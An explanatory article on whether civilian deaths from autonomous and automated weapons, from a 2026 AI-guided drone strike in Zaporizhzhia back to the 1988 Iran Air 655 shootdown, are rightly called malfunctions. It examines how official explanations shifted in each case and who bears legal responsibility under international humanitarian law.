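# Who answers when an autonomous weapon's failure is called a malfunction

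## What does it mean to call a weapon's failure a malfunction?

When a weapon kills people its users did not mean to kill, the armed force behind it often says that the weapon malfunctioned. Strictly, a malfunction is a weapon's departure from how its makers designed it to work. Misconduct is a person's breach of a legal or service duty in designing, approving, deploying or using a weapon. Whether malfunction or misconduct explains a death affects whether anyone goes on trial, who pays the families and what investigators look for. Armed forces have spoken of malfunctions in missiles, cluster munitions and automated air defences. An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening. The term "malfunction" is harder to apply to such a weapon because it can hit something nobody chose while working as designed.

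### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48 (names and ages from The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, 2026). Kramer (2026) gives the fullest account in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, which sets out the findings of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told the paper that this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such an AI system killing civilians.

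According to those investigators, human operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station. Near the station, onboard software was to pick the exact target, most likely the propane tanks, which it had learned to recognise in training. Before that could happen, the drone failed to clear an apartment building, struck the wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on the same reporting.

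Several findings support the claim that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and the one that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which emitted radio signals. Investigators found that the drones contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American chip company Nvidia sells for a few hundred dollars. It was not encrypted, so they could examine the terrain images the drone used to stay on course and code that, they said, showed what kinds of object it had been trained to attack.

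Of these finds, only the code supports the claim that software was to choose the target, and the published reading of the code comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. A missing antenna rules out a pilot steering by radio, but some pilots in this war steer through a fibre-optic cable, and a drone that flies to fixed coordinates needs no pilot. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the wreckage the reporters saw came from two other drones, which had failed to detonate.

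Nvidia confirmed that the newspaper's photographs of those two drones showed a Jetson Orin. It described the module as a consumer product that students, developers and startups buy for many useful purposes. The company does not sell it in Russia, but resellers offer it widely, and according to The Insider, Nvidia said it could not track where each device goes afterwards.

### What may have gone wrong

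A drone might fly into a wall short of its target for several reasons, and people use the word "malfunction" for all of them.

A part may have broken. If a control flap jammed or the motor lost power, the drone did not work as designed, which is a malfunction in the strict sense. Investigators would then examine the wreckage, the factory's records and other drones from the same batch.

Or every part may have worked and the design may simply have been poor. Suppose the navigation software matched the camera's view to its stored images, worked out a path and followed it, and the path ran through a building because the images held too little information about height. Nothing broke, and the next drone on that route would crash in the same place. To call this a malfunction is to use the word loosely, for any result the users did not want. (Software that learned its targets from examples can also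 take one object for another with no part at fault.)

A person may also have made the mistake, by setting the drone's route too low or loading the wrong images, and the drone then flew the route it was given. A force that reports this as a "malfunction" is describing a human error as a mechanical one.

Real cases can involve both a technical fault and misconduct. A part may break because nobody serviced it, or a commander may launch a drone knowing that the type tends to hit buildings. Either is misconduct if the person had a duty to act otherwise, so finding a technical fault does not settle whether anyone committed misconduct.

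If the investigators are right about the intended target in Zaporizhzhia, the blast at the wall was an unintended engagement, meaning a use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. But if the drone had flown as planned, it would have hit propane tanks at a city petrol station. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks, as well as at military recruitment centres, for reasons that remain unclear. A malfunction on the approach could explain why the drone hit the wall, but not why people chose the station before launch.

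### What makes a weapon autonomous

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac, 2021), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, was written when states had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once someone activates them, can find and choose their own targets and use force against them without human intervention. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of governmental experts that has debated these weapons at the United Nations in Geneva, uses nearly the same definition. It covers a combination of weapons and components that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Under the draft, a weapon still counts if a human sets the parameters of the target or if its users employ it only to damage objects.

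The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. That day, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair stated for the record how the group understood the definition. Whether a system meets it depends on what the system can do, not on the purpose its designers had in mind. The chair also distinguished between two situations. In the first, military personnel select a specific group of targets themselves, such as one enemy formation. In the second, they give the system a category of targets and leave it to determine which objects in that category to attack. A system used in this second way falls within the definition.

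On the investigators' account, the Zaporizhzhia drone also meets the definition, since the operators chose the place and the software was to choose the object. The operators could be said to have picked the tanks at the named station themselves, as a group much like a formation, if they had loaded a picture of those particular tanks. The investigators instead describe software with a general ability to recognise propane tanks. Earlier drones on both sides of the war fall outside the definition because a remote pilot selects the target and software only steers the last stretch. *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the United States Military Academy, treats the capacity to select a target as the core of the concept.

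The definition is the closest thing states have to common ground, but it is not law. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) called the September report significantly watered down. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference that received it in November gave no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

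Users' surprise at what an autonomous weapon strikes is poor evidence that it malfunctioned. Boulanin and colleagues explain that the environment partly triggers such a weapon, through its sensors, so the people who launch it will not necessarily know the exact target, place or time of the attack. When a missile with fixed coordinates lands somewhere else, something has usually gone wrong with the missile or the coordinates. But an autonomous weapon that strikes an object its users had never seen may be working as intended.

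### What an attacker owes to civilians

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs how armed conflict is fought, whatever the technology. Even states that oppose new rules accept this. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records Russia's delegate saying at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that this law applies to weapons with artificial intelligence, and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes. The GGE on LAWS text places the obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not machines", so a soldier cannot hand them over to a weapon. Three duties matter most when a weapon goes astray. They are set out mainly in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, and also bind states as customary law.

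The duty of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. T4P's *Legal Assessment of an FPV Drone Attack* applies this duty to drone pilots in Ukraine, who may not intentionally attack civilians except while those civilians are taking a direct part in hostilities. A petrol station is ordinarily a civilian object. It can become a military objective if, for example, an army fuels its trucks there and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage, so whether it is lawful to target one depends on facts that a camera pointed at propane tanks cannot show. In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed confining autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, which would rule out petrol stations. Distinction also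 forbids weapons that users cannot direct at a specific military objective. geopolemic's *Autonomous Lethal Drones* reads this as requiring at least a reasonable probability that a weapon will hit its intended target, a standard that a drone that regularly flew into buildings might not meet.

An attack on a lawful target must still be proportionate. Attackers may go ahead knowing that civilians will probably be hurt, but not if the harm they expect is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Proportionality depends on what a reasonable commander would have expected beforehand, so the number of dead alone does not settle it. A crash that nobody could have foreseen does not by itself make an attack disproportionate. But if a commander knows that one drone in ten comes down short of its target, and the route crosses a crowded street, the expected harm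 includes harm from those crashes, even if each one is a malfunction.

Feasible precautions are the practicable steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. They include choosing weapons and methods that limit civilian harm, and calling off an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. Nobody can call off an attack after launch if the drone has no link to an operator, so its users have to take their precautions earlier. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS lists some: limits on the types of target, the area and duration of the operation, and the number of attacks, as well as a way to deactivate the weapon or make it destroy itself. The duty to choose weapons that limit civilian harm can also favour autonomy. Kramer reports that a self-targeting drone can be more accurate than a munition that flies to coordinates. Some experts would even require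 artificial intelligence in future weapons, because such a weapon can make a decision before it strikes, which an unguided bomb or an ordinary shell cannot do. Either argument helps an attacker only if the weapon does perform better in the conditions where it is used and the target was lawful.

### Who may have to answer

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) discusses an unconfirmed Ukrainian test from around mid-2024, in which ten drones reportedly cut their communications link and killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. It asks whether the engineers, the company, the commander or the state would be accountable for such a system. Engineers and commanders are both individuals under the law, so the possible parties are individuals, companies and states, and each kind faces very different consequences.

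A state answers to other states, and sometimes to courts, for breaking its international obligations. Under the legal rule of attribution, the conduct of a state's soldiers and officials counts as the state's own. A state cannot be imprisoned, but it has a duty to stop the unlawful conduct and make reparation, which may mean compensation or an acknowledgement of the wrong.

At worst, an individual could be prosecuted for war crimes and imprisoned; a lesser penalty would be discipline within the service. Criminal liability depends partly on the person's state of mind, and an honest mistake will often be a defence. The word "malfunction" is therefore most useful to the operator or commander, who can say that the deaths were unintended.

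A company more often faces a lawsuit over a defective product, a dispute with its customer, or penalties for breaking export controls. Much depends on what the company did. The firm that built the drone put a warhead on it. Nvidia says it made a general-purpose computer that reached Russia through resellers, and that it had no part in deciding what the software would look for. Whoever wrote and trained that software is most closely connected to the choice of propane tanks, but the published accounts do not name them.

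An explanation that clears one of these parties may not clear the others. Suppose a faulty motor caused the crash at the wall. An operator with no reason to expect the fault has a good defence to a criminal charge, but the factory has a great deal to explain. The operator's innocence also does not settle whether the state broke its obligations by sending an armed drone to a petrol station in a city. Now suppose the drone worked as built and the design was bad. The manufacturer can say it delivered what the ministry ordered, the ministry can say its tests found no problem, and the operator can say nobody warned him about tall buildings. All three may be telling the truth. If the operator made a routing error instead, that would largely clear the factory, but carelessness over a route falls far short of a war crime.

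Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026) draws on Boulanin's later work to argue that so many people are involved, from coders to commanders, that no one person holds responsibility. The article maintains that the law has not changed, since states remain responsible for wrongful acts and courts can still try individuals for war crimes. The difficulty is finding the human decision to which those rules apply. Boulanin and colleagues go further and make traceability a condition of lawful use, because without it nobody could assess who was responsible for a violation. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could trace something because the module was not encrypted. If it had been, the force that launched the drone might have been the only party able to say whether a part broke, the design was poor or someone made a mistake, and it would have had a strong motive to favour one of those explanations.

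The operators in this case chose a petrol station, and software was to choose the object to strike. If such a weapon kills the wrong people and no part of it has broken, has it malfunctioned? If it has, who does that excuse, the state, the individual or the company?

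## What followed when misfires were blamed on malfunctions?

Armed forces gave technical explanations for stray weapons long before any drone had software to pick its own target. Five incidents between 1982 and 2025 show some of what can happen after a stray weapon lands. Two hurt nobody, and the other three each killed at least ten people.

### A missile that fired without its key

On 6 September 1982 the Danish frigate Peder Skram was sailing to a NATO exercise when one of its American-made Harpoon anti-ship missiles launched unexpectedly. It flew 34 kilometres at low altitude, cut several power lines and exploded among holiday cottages at Lumsås, on the coast of Zealand. A retired couple were at home about a hundred metres away. According to Balsved's *Missile Incident at Lumsaas*, the blast destroyed four cottages and damaged almost 130 others, but injured nobody.

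Commander Henning Olsen, the navy's leading expert on the Harpoon, was on board testing the system after replacing several parts. He admitted that he might have ignored some blinking lights that should have made him stop. But according to the manuals, no missile could launch unless someone turned a special key in the control panel, and the key was in the captain's safe.

The day after the launch, the navy's judge advocate, a legal officer, told Olsen that he was not responsible and that one or more technical failures had caused it. The navy's equipment command thought Harpoons on other ships might have the same problem, so crews disconnected the cables on all of them. A week after the accident, the head of that command, Rear Admiral Mads Michelsen, told the judge advocate that the cause was human error. By 25 September the new explanation had reached New Zealand, where The Press' *Missile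 ‘error’* (1982) quoted a Danish defence spokesman as saying it was probably human error and not a malfunction.

Danish politicians later argued about what had happened that week. Pelle Voigt, an opposition member, told parliament that navy experts had drafted a press release ruling out an operating error on the ship, and that the defence command had stopped it (Folketingstidende, *Første behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 14*, 1984). He said representatives of the manufacturer, McDonnell Douglas, and of the US Navy had then arrived in Denmark, terrified of losing a Harpoon sale to Greece. According to the motion under debate, Albrechtsen and Holmsgård's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om fjernelse af ukontrollable missiler* (1984), the press release did go out, and the company and the US Navy were upset afterwards. Both versions come from opponents of the missile, and the motion relies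 on newspaper reports.

A letter that the defence minister, Hans Engell, published in a newspaper in September 1983 is better evidence of what was at stake. In the letter, which Voigt read out, Engell wrote that a technical fault could have had serious consequences for the readiness of every country that had Harpoons. So in Denmark human error was a more convenient explanation than a malfunction, the reverse of what people usually suspect when an armed force blames its equipment.

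The government set up a commission court, a judicial inquiry, which blamed Olsen alone. It found him in obvious dereliction of duty for departing from the manual, testing superficially and failing to respond to the control panel. According to Albrechtsen and Holmsgård, the court also conceded that the system had a "design weakness" but denied that this was a design fault. Its report also mentioned a July 1981 accident in which the American destroyer Coontz fired a Harpoon by mistake during a similar test. The US Navy attributed that accident to human error. McDonnell Douglas then warned the US Navy that a missile might launch if testers did not follow the manual precisely. The Danish navy did not know about the incident and had not changed its procedures.

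The West German navy, which also had Harpoons, ran its own tests. According to a Danish newspaper report cited in the motion, the Germans followed the prescribed procedure eight times, and each time a missile would have fired if they had not disconnected it first. Voigt quoted a line from the German report confirming that a missile nobody had selected could ignite, and he told parliament that this happened without any departure from the manual. Engell objected to the translation, arguing that the German term meant a weak point in the design, not a design fault.

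If the newspaper reported the results correctly, the system would fire in all eight of eight correctly performed tests, which means the design was poor, not that a part was broken. The launch was then not a malfunction in the strict sense, but it also required no mistake by the man at the panel. The distinction would have been little comfort to Olsen or to anyone in the missile's path. Shortly before the debate, Engell had told parliament about a different technical problem, a defective fuse and a defective circuit board on the Peder Skram. Those would have been malfunctions in the strict sense, but Voigt doubted that anyone who had examined the ship would confirm them. If the German results were sound, the launch could be explained without them.

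Olsen's case went to the Copenhagen city court, but his heart trouble delayed it and it was still pending in March 1984. One member of parliament complained that what had begun as a military prosecution had been reduced to talk of a fine. Press coverage had meanwhile led the government to set up a second commission court, which reported that July. Balsved writes that this court again held Olsen guilty, but also that it reduced the charges against him to almost nothing. Balsved mentions no acquittal. The court found no basis for prosecuting anyone else because the time limit in military criminal law had expired.

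The Danish state compensated the cottage owners and then took legal action against McDonnell Douglas in St Louis. The company, the one party that the first inquiry had declined to blame, settled for the amount the state had agreed to pay the owners. A settlement is not an admission of fault, since a firm may pay to avoid a long trial.

Engell also told parliament that by the end of 1982 every Harpoon unit had a locked belt over the socket for the ignition cable, so that nobody could connect it by accident, and that the navy had updated its manuals. Voigt asked why the testing procedure needed rewriting if it had been sound.

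A Danish Harpoon caused another alarm in April 2024, when the live missile's booster rocket became active during a test in harbour on the frigate Niels Juel and the crew could not switch it off. The armed forces called this a technical error and warned that the missile might launch and drop fragments into the sea, according to the Associated Press' *Denmark says a navy missile with a tech error might launch unintentionally*. As in 1982, that explanation came at once, while the crew was still dealing with the problem.

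### Three officers dismissed in India

India also first blamed a malfunction for a misfire, and later human error. On 9 March 2022 a BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia, took off from a base near Ambala and came down 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, according to The Tribune. The unarmed missile damaged a wall in a residential area, with no reported casualties.

Two days later the Indian defence ministry announced that a technical malfunction during routine maintenance had led to the accidental firing. It called the incident "deeply regrettable", as DW's *India reports 'accidental firing' of missile into Pakistan* (2022) relates, and the government ordered a high-level court of enquiry. An explanation was urgent because both countries have nuclear weapons and Pakistan had to judge whether the missile was an attack. Pakistan did not fire back, as Kimball notes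 in *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. The important word for Pakistan was "accidental". Blaming a careless officer would have reassured Pakistan about as much, or as little, as blaming a broken part, since in either case India could launch a missile at its neighbour without deciding to.

On 23 August the air force announced that the inquiry had blamed "deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures by three officers" and held those three primarily responsible, and that the government had ended their service with immediate effect, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The investigators had looked at the role of at least four officials. Press accounts disagree about the three officers' ranks. The Tribune lists a group captain and two wing commanders, while The Quint's *BrahMos ‘Misfire’* lists a group captain, a wing commander and a squadron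 leader. There were signs of this change of explanation in May, when an air force source told Janes that the inquiry was concentrating on the actions of a group captain and several other officers.

There are reasons to be cautious about the finding. An air vice marshal led the inquiry, so the air force was investigating itself, and "deviation" does not tell an outsider which step somebody skipped or how the missile should have responded. The Harpoon case is another reason for caution, because a launcher that fires when someone skips a maintenance step has a design weakness, even if the officer was also at fault. Blaming three officers also protected the missile's reputation, though that does not make the finding false.

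An opinion article in The Quint criticised both versions. Its author thought the incident too serious for the ministry to pass off as a technical malfunction, but also questioned whether a court of inquiry could lawfully recommend punishment and whether the process had moved too fast. Dismissal ends a career without the proof that a criminal conviction requires. It is unclear whether India paid anything for the wall.

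### A settlement over flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243 crashed near Aktau, Kazakhstan, after a Russian air-defence missile exploded close to it over Russia. The crash killed 38 people and injured 29, according to Euronews (2026).

Three days after the crash, President Vladimir Putin apologised to President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan that the incident had taken place in Russian airspace, but the Kremlin did not yet say what had caused the damage. Fortune (2024) reported that Aliyev's office was more specific, pointing to holes in the fuselage, injuries from objects that had entered the cabin in flight, and survivors' testimony. Because the aircraft had come down outside Russia, other countries also had access to this evidence.

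More than nine months later, on 9 October 2025, Putin gave Aliyev a fuller explanation in Dushanbe, the capital of Tajikistan. According to the Kremlin's transcript, *Meeting with President of Azerbaijan Ilham Aliyev* (2025), one factor he named was that Russia had been tracking three Ukrainian drones that crossed its border that night, one of which was in the air at the time. Another was "technical malfunctions" in the Russian air-defence system. He said two missiles had exploded perhaps ten metres from the aircraft, possibly because they self-destructed, and fragments had done most of the damage. He added that air traffic controllers had advised the pilot to land at Makhachkala, in southern Russia, but the pilot had decided to return home and then to fly to Kazakhstan.

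Putin did not identify the part that malfunctioned. His account of the explosions does not fill the gap, because many air-defence missiles carry a fuse that sets off the warhead near an aircraft so that fragments will bring it down. An explosion ten metres away is roughly what such a missile should produce when it works. If the missiles did destroy themselves, then that mechanism worked too, though far too close to the aircraft. The harder thing to explain is why anyone, or any automatic function, launched two missiles that ended up beside an airliner. The operators may have taken it for a drone, or a radar or computer may have misled them, or they may have fired at a real drone and the missiles went astray. Putin's mention of the drones would fit any of these, and only some of them involve a malfunction. (Inquiries into other air-defence systems have had to separate the same possibilities.)

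Putin promised compensation and a "legal assessment" of the actions of all the officials involved. Such an assessment would make little sense if equipment alone were to blame. Aliyev thanked him for the information. Carnegie Politika (2025) describes the exchange as the sudden end of a public quarrel, with Aliyev accepting the apology and the promises to pay and to punish those responsible, and declaring the matter resolved.

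The dispute was not quite resolved. The two governments had already clashed over compensation. In September 2025 Russia's foreign ministry said that insurance claims of almost $4.5 million, for deaths and injuries among 46 of the 62 passengers, had been fully settled. Azerbaijan's foreign ministry called this misleading, because the payments came from the airline's own insurance contract and did not replace what Russia owed, according to OC Media's *Russia agrees to pay compensation for Azerbaijan Airlines crash*. In February 2026 Opinio Juris' *Aerial Incident of 25 December 2024*, a legal analysis, concluded that Russia had committed an internationally wrongful act. It noted that Azerbaijan had recently indicated it might sue, most likely under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, which requires negotiation before a case can reach judges.

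On 15 April 2026 the Russian and Azerbaijani foreign ministries announced a settlement, including compensation, for the AZAL plane crash. They attributed the crash to the "unintended operation of an air defense system" in Russian airspace, according to *Russia to pay compensation to Azerbaijan for AZAL plane crash* (Novruz, 2026). They gave no amount, list of recipients or timetable for payment.

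The phrase "unintended operation" is weaker than Putin's "malfunction", which is a claim about equipment that an engineer could in principle confirm or refute. An "unintended operation" could result from a short circuit, a confused operator, a bad order or a poor design, so the phrase commits Russia only to the position that nobody meant to hit the airliner. Azerbaijan could sign the statement without endorsing the malfunction claim, which Russia did not have to withdraw. A lawsuit might have forced Russia to produce launch records or explain why it would not. The settlement promised the families money but left the cause vague, and the ministries' wording does not reveal whether any official was punished.

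### Two misses in wartime

On 13 July 2025 an Israeli munition struck people queuing at a water distribution point in Nuseirat, in central Gaza. Al-Awda Hospital received the bodies of ten people, six of them children. A witness quoted in Associated Press' *At least 30 killed in Israeli strikes on Gaza* (2025) counted around 20 children and 14 adults in the queue. One of the dead was Siraj Khaled Ibrahim, aged 12.

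The Israeli military told ABC News that it had been aiming at a member of Islamic Jihad, an armed Palestinian group. It said that "a technical error with the munition" had made the weapon fall dozens of metres from the target, and that the incident was under review. Euronews (2025) quotes the military using both that phrase and "technical malfunction". In both cases the military blamed the weapon, not the coordinates or the person who entered them.

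Outsiders can check little of this. Fragments may identify the type of munition, and witnesses can establish where it landed and who was there. But measuring a miss requires knowing the point of aim, and finding its cause requires data about the guidance and release, all of which the military holds. Ukrainian investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the attacker's computer, whereas in Nuseirat the force that fired the weapon was reviewing its own conduct with its own records.

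Even if the malfunction explanation is entirely true, it accounts only for the last few dozen metres of the weapon's path. It does not establish what the attackers knew about the queue, whether they had considered that this type of munition sometimes misses by that distance, or whether they could have waited. More than thirty people were lining up for water in the open, and they would have been hard to miss for anyone who checked the area.

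On the morning of 7 May 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, aircraft released two containers of cluster bombs aimed at the airport in the Serbian city of Niš, but the bombs fell near the city centre. Military Wiki's *Cluster bombing of Niš* gives 14 dead and 28 injured, and identifies the aircraft as Dutch F-16s. Reporting from Belgrade a week later, Peric-Zimonjic (1999) wrote in *NATO Cluster Bombs Spray Death* that 18 people were killed while shopping at an open market.

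A cluster bomb is a container that opens in the air and scatters many bomblets, or submunitions, over an area, so it can fail in more ways than a single bomb. If the container opens too early, the bomblets spread over ground the crew never aimed at, which would be a malfunction in the strict sense. But bomblets can also land in the same streets with every part working, if the crew releases the bomb at the wrong moment or a planner enters the wrong position. Knowing that bomblets hit those streets is not enough to tell which of these happened. Records of the release and a map of where each bomblet fell would help.

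Even a container that opens on time can leave unexploded bomblets behind. Human Rights Watch's *Ticking Time Bombs* condemned NATO's use of cluster bombs in the campaign because so many bomblets failed to explode and lay on the ground like landmines. Peric-Zimonjic describes how a boy in Kosovo named Adem Muncaj found a bright orange object that looked like a soft drink can and took it home, where it exploded and killed him and seven relatives. A bomblet that fails to explode on impact has malfunctioned. But armed forces know that a share of them will fail, so calling the failure a malfunction does not show that the family's deaths were unforeseeable.

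### Which explanations survived?

Peder Skram comes closest to a case in which the technical explanation survived inquiry, though both commission courts held Olsen at fault. The German tests and the claim against the manufacturer revived that explanation, which lay in a weak design more than a broken part. Someone who trusts the courts over the newspaper's report of the tests would instead group Peder Skram with the cases in which the technical explanation was replaced by human error.

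Based on the Indian air force's account, the BrahMos misfire was caused by human error. India withdrew its first explanation, a malfunction, and dismissed three people, which an armed force would be unlikely to do if it could point to a faulty component. But no outsider is known to have examined the launcher.

Outsiders could not test the claim of a malfunction in the cases of flight 8243 and Nuseirat, though they could test more about the flight. Holes in the fuselage showed that something had struck the aircraft from outside, as Russia eventually admitted, but the evidence of why it was launched was in Russian equipment and records. At Nuseirat, even the distance of the miss is known only from the attacker's statement. Niš does not fit any of these groups, because the location of the bombs can prove only that they missed.

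Five cases are too few to show how often claims of malfunction are true, and these five became known because they were dramatic, embarrassed somebody important, or killed many people. A fault that engineers quickly confirmed and repaired would seldom make the news, which makes malfunction claims look less reliable than they are. Killings that nobody outside the armed force heard about are missing too, and their absence may make the claims look more reliable. The cases are hard to compare as well. The two that ended in a published finding against named or numbered officers were peacetime accidents without casualties, and the state had time to question its own crew and inspect its own launcher. The deadly ones happened during wars, when a finding of fault could also have supported a criminal charge or a claim by an enemy.

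The five cases show that an official explanation can change within a week, and that the second may be no sounder than the first. One party can also be blamed while another pays, as when a Danish officer faced charges and an American company covered the damage. Russia agreed to compensate Azerbaijan without publicly settling whether a machine or a person had failed.

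## What did inquiries into automated air defences find?

Russia has not explained publicly how its air defences came to fire at flight 8243. Investigators learned far more about some earlier shootdowns because they could compare the radar data with the crews' actions. In 1988, the computer on an American cruiser had the right information about an Iranian airliner, but the crew misinterpreted it. In 2003, the software of an American missile battery misclassified a British jet as a missile, and the crew accepted the classification.

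### How software labels an aircraft

An air-defence radar sends out pulses, and its computer links successive echoes into a track, a running record of one object's position, altitude, speed and heading. The system can also send the object a radio query, which an aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment answers with a code. Civilian and military aircraft both use IFF Mode III, while Mode II is military and Mode IV is encrypted. A correct Mode IV reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because an airliner cannot give that reply and a friendly jet's equipment may have failed.

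Rules then turn the measurements into a label. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes one such rule for the computer of the cruiser USS Vincennes. The computer was to label an unidentified track "assumed enemy" if the object was flying at 1,150 to 2,200 knots, above 55,000 feet and within a certain band of distances from the ship. An airliner climbing through 13,000 feet at 380 knots meets neither the speed nor the altitude condition. Because the rule only makes comparisons, anyone with the measurements can work out the result by hand.

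The crew's role depends on the mode. In a fully automatic mode, the software chooses the target and fires, and people can only stop it. One of the Vincennes's short-range guns was in automatic mode on the day the ship shot down the airliner, but its "hold fire" setting was on. To launch the long-range missiles, operators had to press a series of buttons and the captain had to turn a key. The Patriot missile crew that shot down the British jet also decided to launch, although the software had already labelled the track and they had little time to question it. Because people decided to launch in both cases, neither system was acting as an autonomous weapon in the strict sense.

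### Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. In a statement that day, President Ronald Reagan said that the aircraft had ignored repeated warnings and that the shootdown appeared to be "a proper defensive action" (Reagan Library, 1988).

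Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the military inquiry. Analysts at a navy laboratory in Virginia used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct the flight second by second and identify many of the buttons that operators had pressed. The tapes contradicted the crew's account on two important points.

According to the tapes, the airliner sent a Mode III code, 6760, from take-off until the missiles hit. But the sailor in charge of identification saw a Mode II code, 1100, which the ship's crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and he announced a possible F-14. Fogarty's team traced this to the way his console worked. He had selected the airliner as it left the airport, and the console kept picking up replies from that area unless he moved its search area by hand. He didn't move it for almost 90 seconds. The console could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground, because that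 day's atmospheric conditions could have carried the signal as far as the ship.

The tapes also show the airliner climbing the whole way. Yet the sailor reporting on air contacts called out that it was descending, as an attacker might, and several colleagues remembered a descent too. One recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet at a range of six miles. The airliner was actually at that position 33 seconds after the missiles struck, as it fell towards the sea. Fogarty's team thought the sailor might have mixed up range and altitude. Navy medical specialists suggested that he had unconsciously made the data fit his belief that the aircraft was a fighter. The captain's large display could not show live altitudes, so he had to rely on what people told him or look at another screen.

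Another possible source of confusion, the reuse of a track number, received less attention. For about a minute the Vincennes tracked the airliner as 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship had given it. A British warship soon reused 4474 for a friendly strike aircraft more than a hundred miles away. Around two minutes before the launch, an operator on the Vincennes called up 4474 for five seconds. The strike aircraft was flying at 448 knots, close to the 445 knots the Vincennes later reported for its target, while the airliner was doing about 380. Fogarty ruled out a mix-up because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131, but somebody could still have looked up the old number. The similar speeds may be a coincidence. If they are not, the system for sharing track numbers contributed to the error, even though it was working as designed.

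The frigate USS Sides was 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Its captain noted an altitude of 11,000 feet and judged the aircraft no threat, partly because it would not pass close to his ship and he had detected no radar signals from it. One of his crew identified it as an Iranian passenger flight. His decision was easier, since the airliner was not coming towards him and he was not in a gun battle, but it shows that a crew could track the aircraft without taking it for a fighter. On the Vincennes, too, an officer told the captain that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, and fired about three minutes later.

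Fogarty concluded that the Vincennes's combat system, Aegis, had worked as designed, and that the captain, Will Rogers, might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, pointed out that Aegis had never been sold as a system that could identify types of aircraft. *No Navy comment on Vincennes report* (The Press, August 1988) also attributed the disaster to human errors rather than a major malfunction. This explanation was convenient for a navy that was using Aegis in battle almost for the first time, much as human error had been the more convenient explanation for the Danish Harpoon, but in this case the tapes support it.

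Fogarty recommended that the navy consider putting altitude on the large displays and making the IFF console follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the displays to show altitude trends and to separate crucial information better from the rest. The inquiry findings therefore do not show that the design was good, since a crew can misuse equipment partly because its designers made it hard to use correctly.

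A written rule for people, not software, also contributed. The regional command had ordered its ships to label all tracks from Iran "unknown assumed enemy", so the airliner was a suspected attacker before anyone mentioned an F-14. Crowe thought the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because they would still have had to treat the aircraft as hostile. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, had the order corrected.

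Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the navy, and Crowe put the principal responsibility on Iran, for letting an airliner fly into a gunfight. Crist was harsher about the captain's main adviser on air threats. He wrote that a quick look at the console in front of the adviser would have shown the altitude increasing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* also described an officer's failure to verify what he was passing to the captain. Crist had reported an administrative censure, but a memorandum to him, in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), directed that it "should be withdrawn". (Iran's later claim against the United States ended in a settlement.)

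American officers were judging an American ship, so their verdict on blame deserves some caution. Their account of the data is more credible because it embarrassed the crew and undermined the ship's initial report that the aircraft was descending.

### Two jets taken for missiles

The United States sent Patriot batteries to the 2003 Iraq war to shoot down ballistic missiles. The batteries could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. Early on 23 March, local time, one of them shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator.

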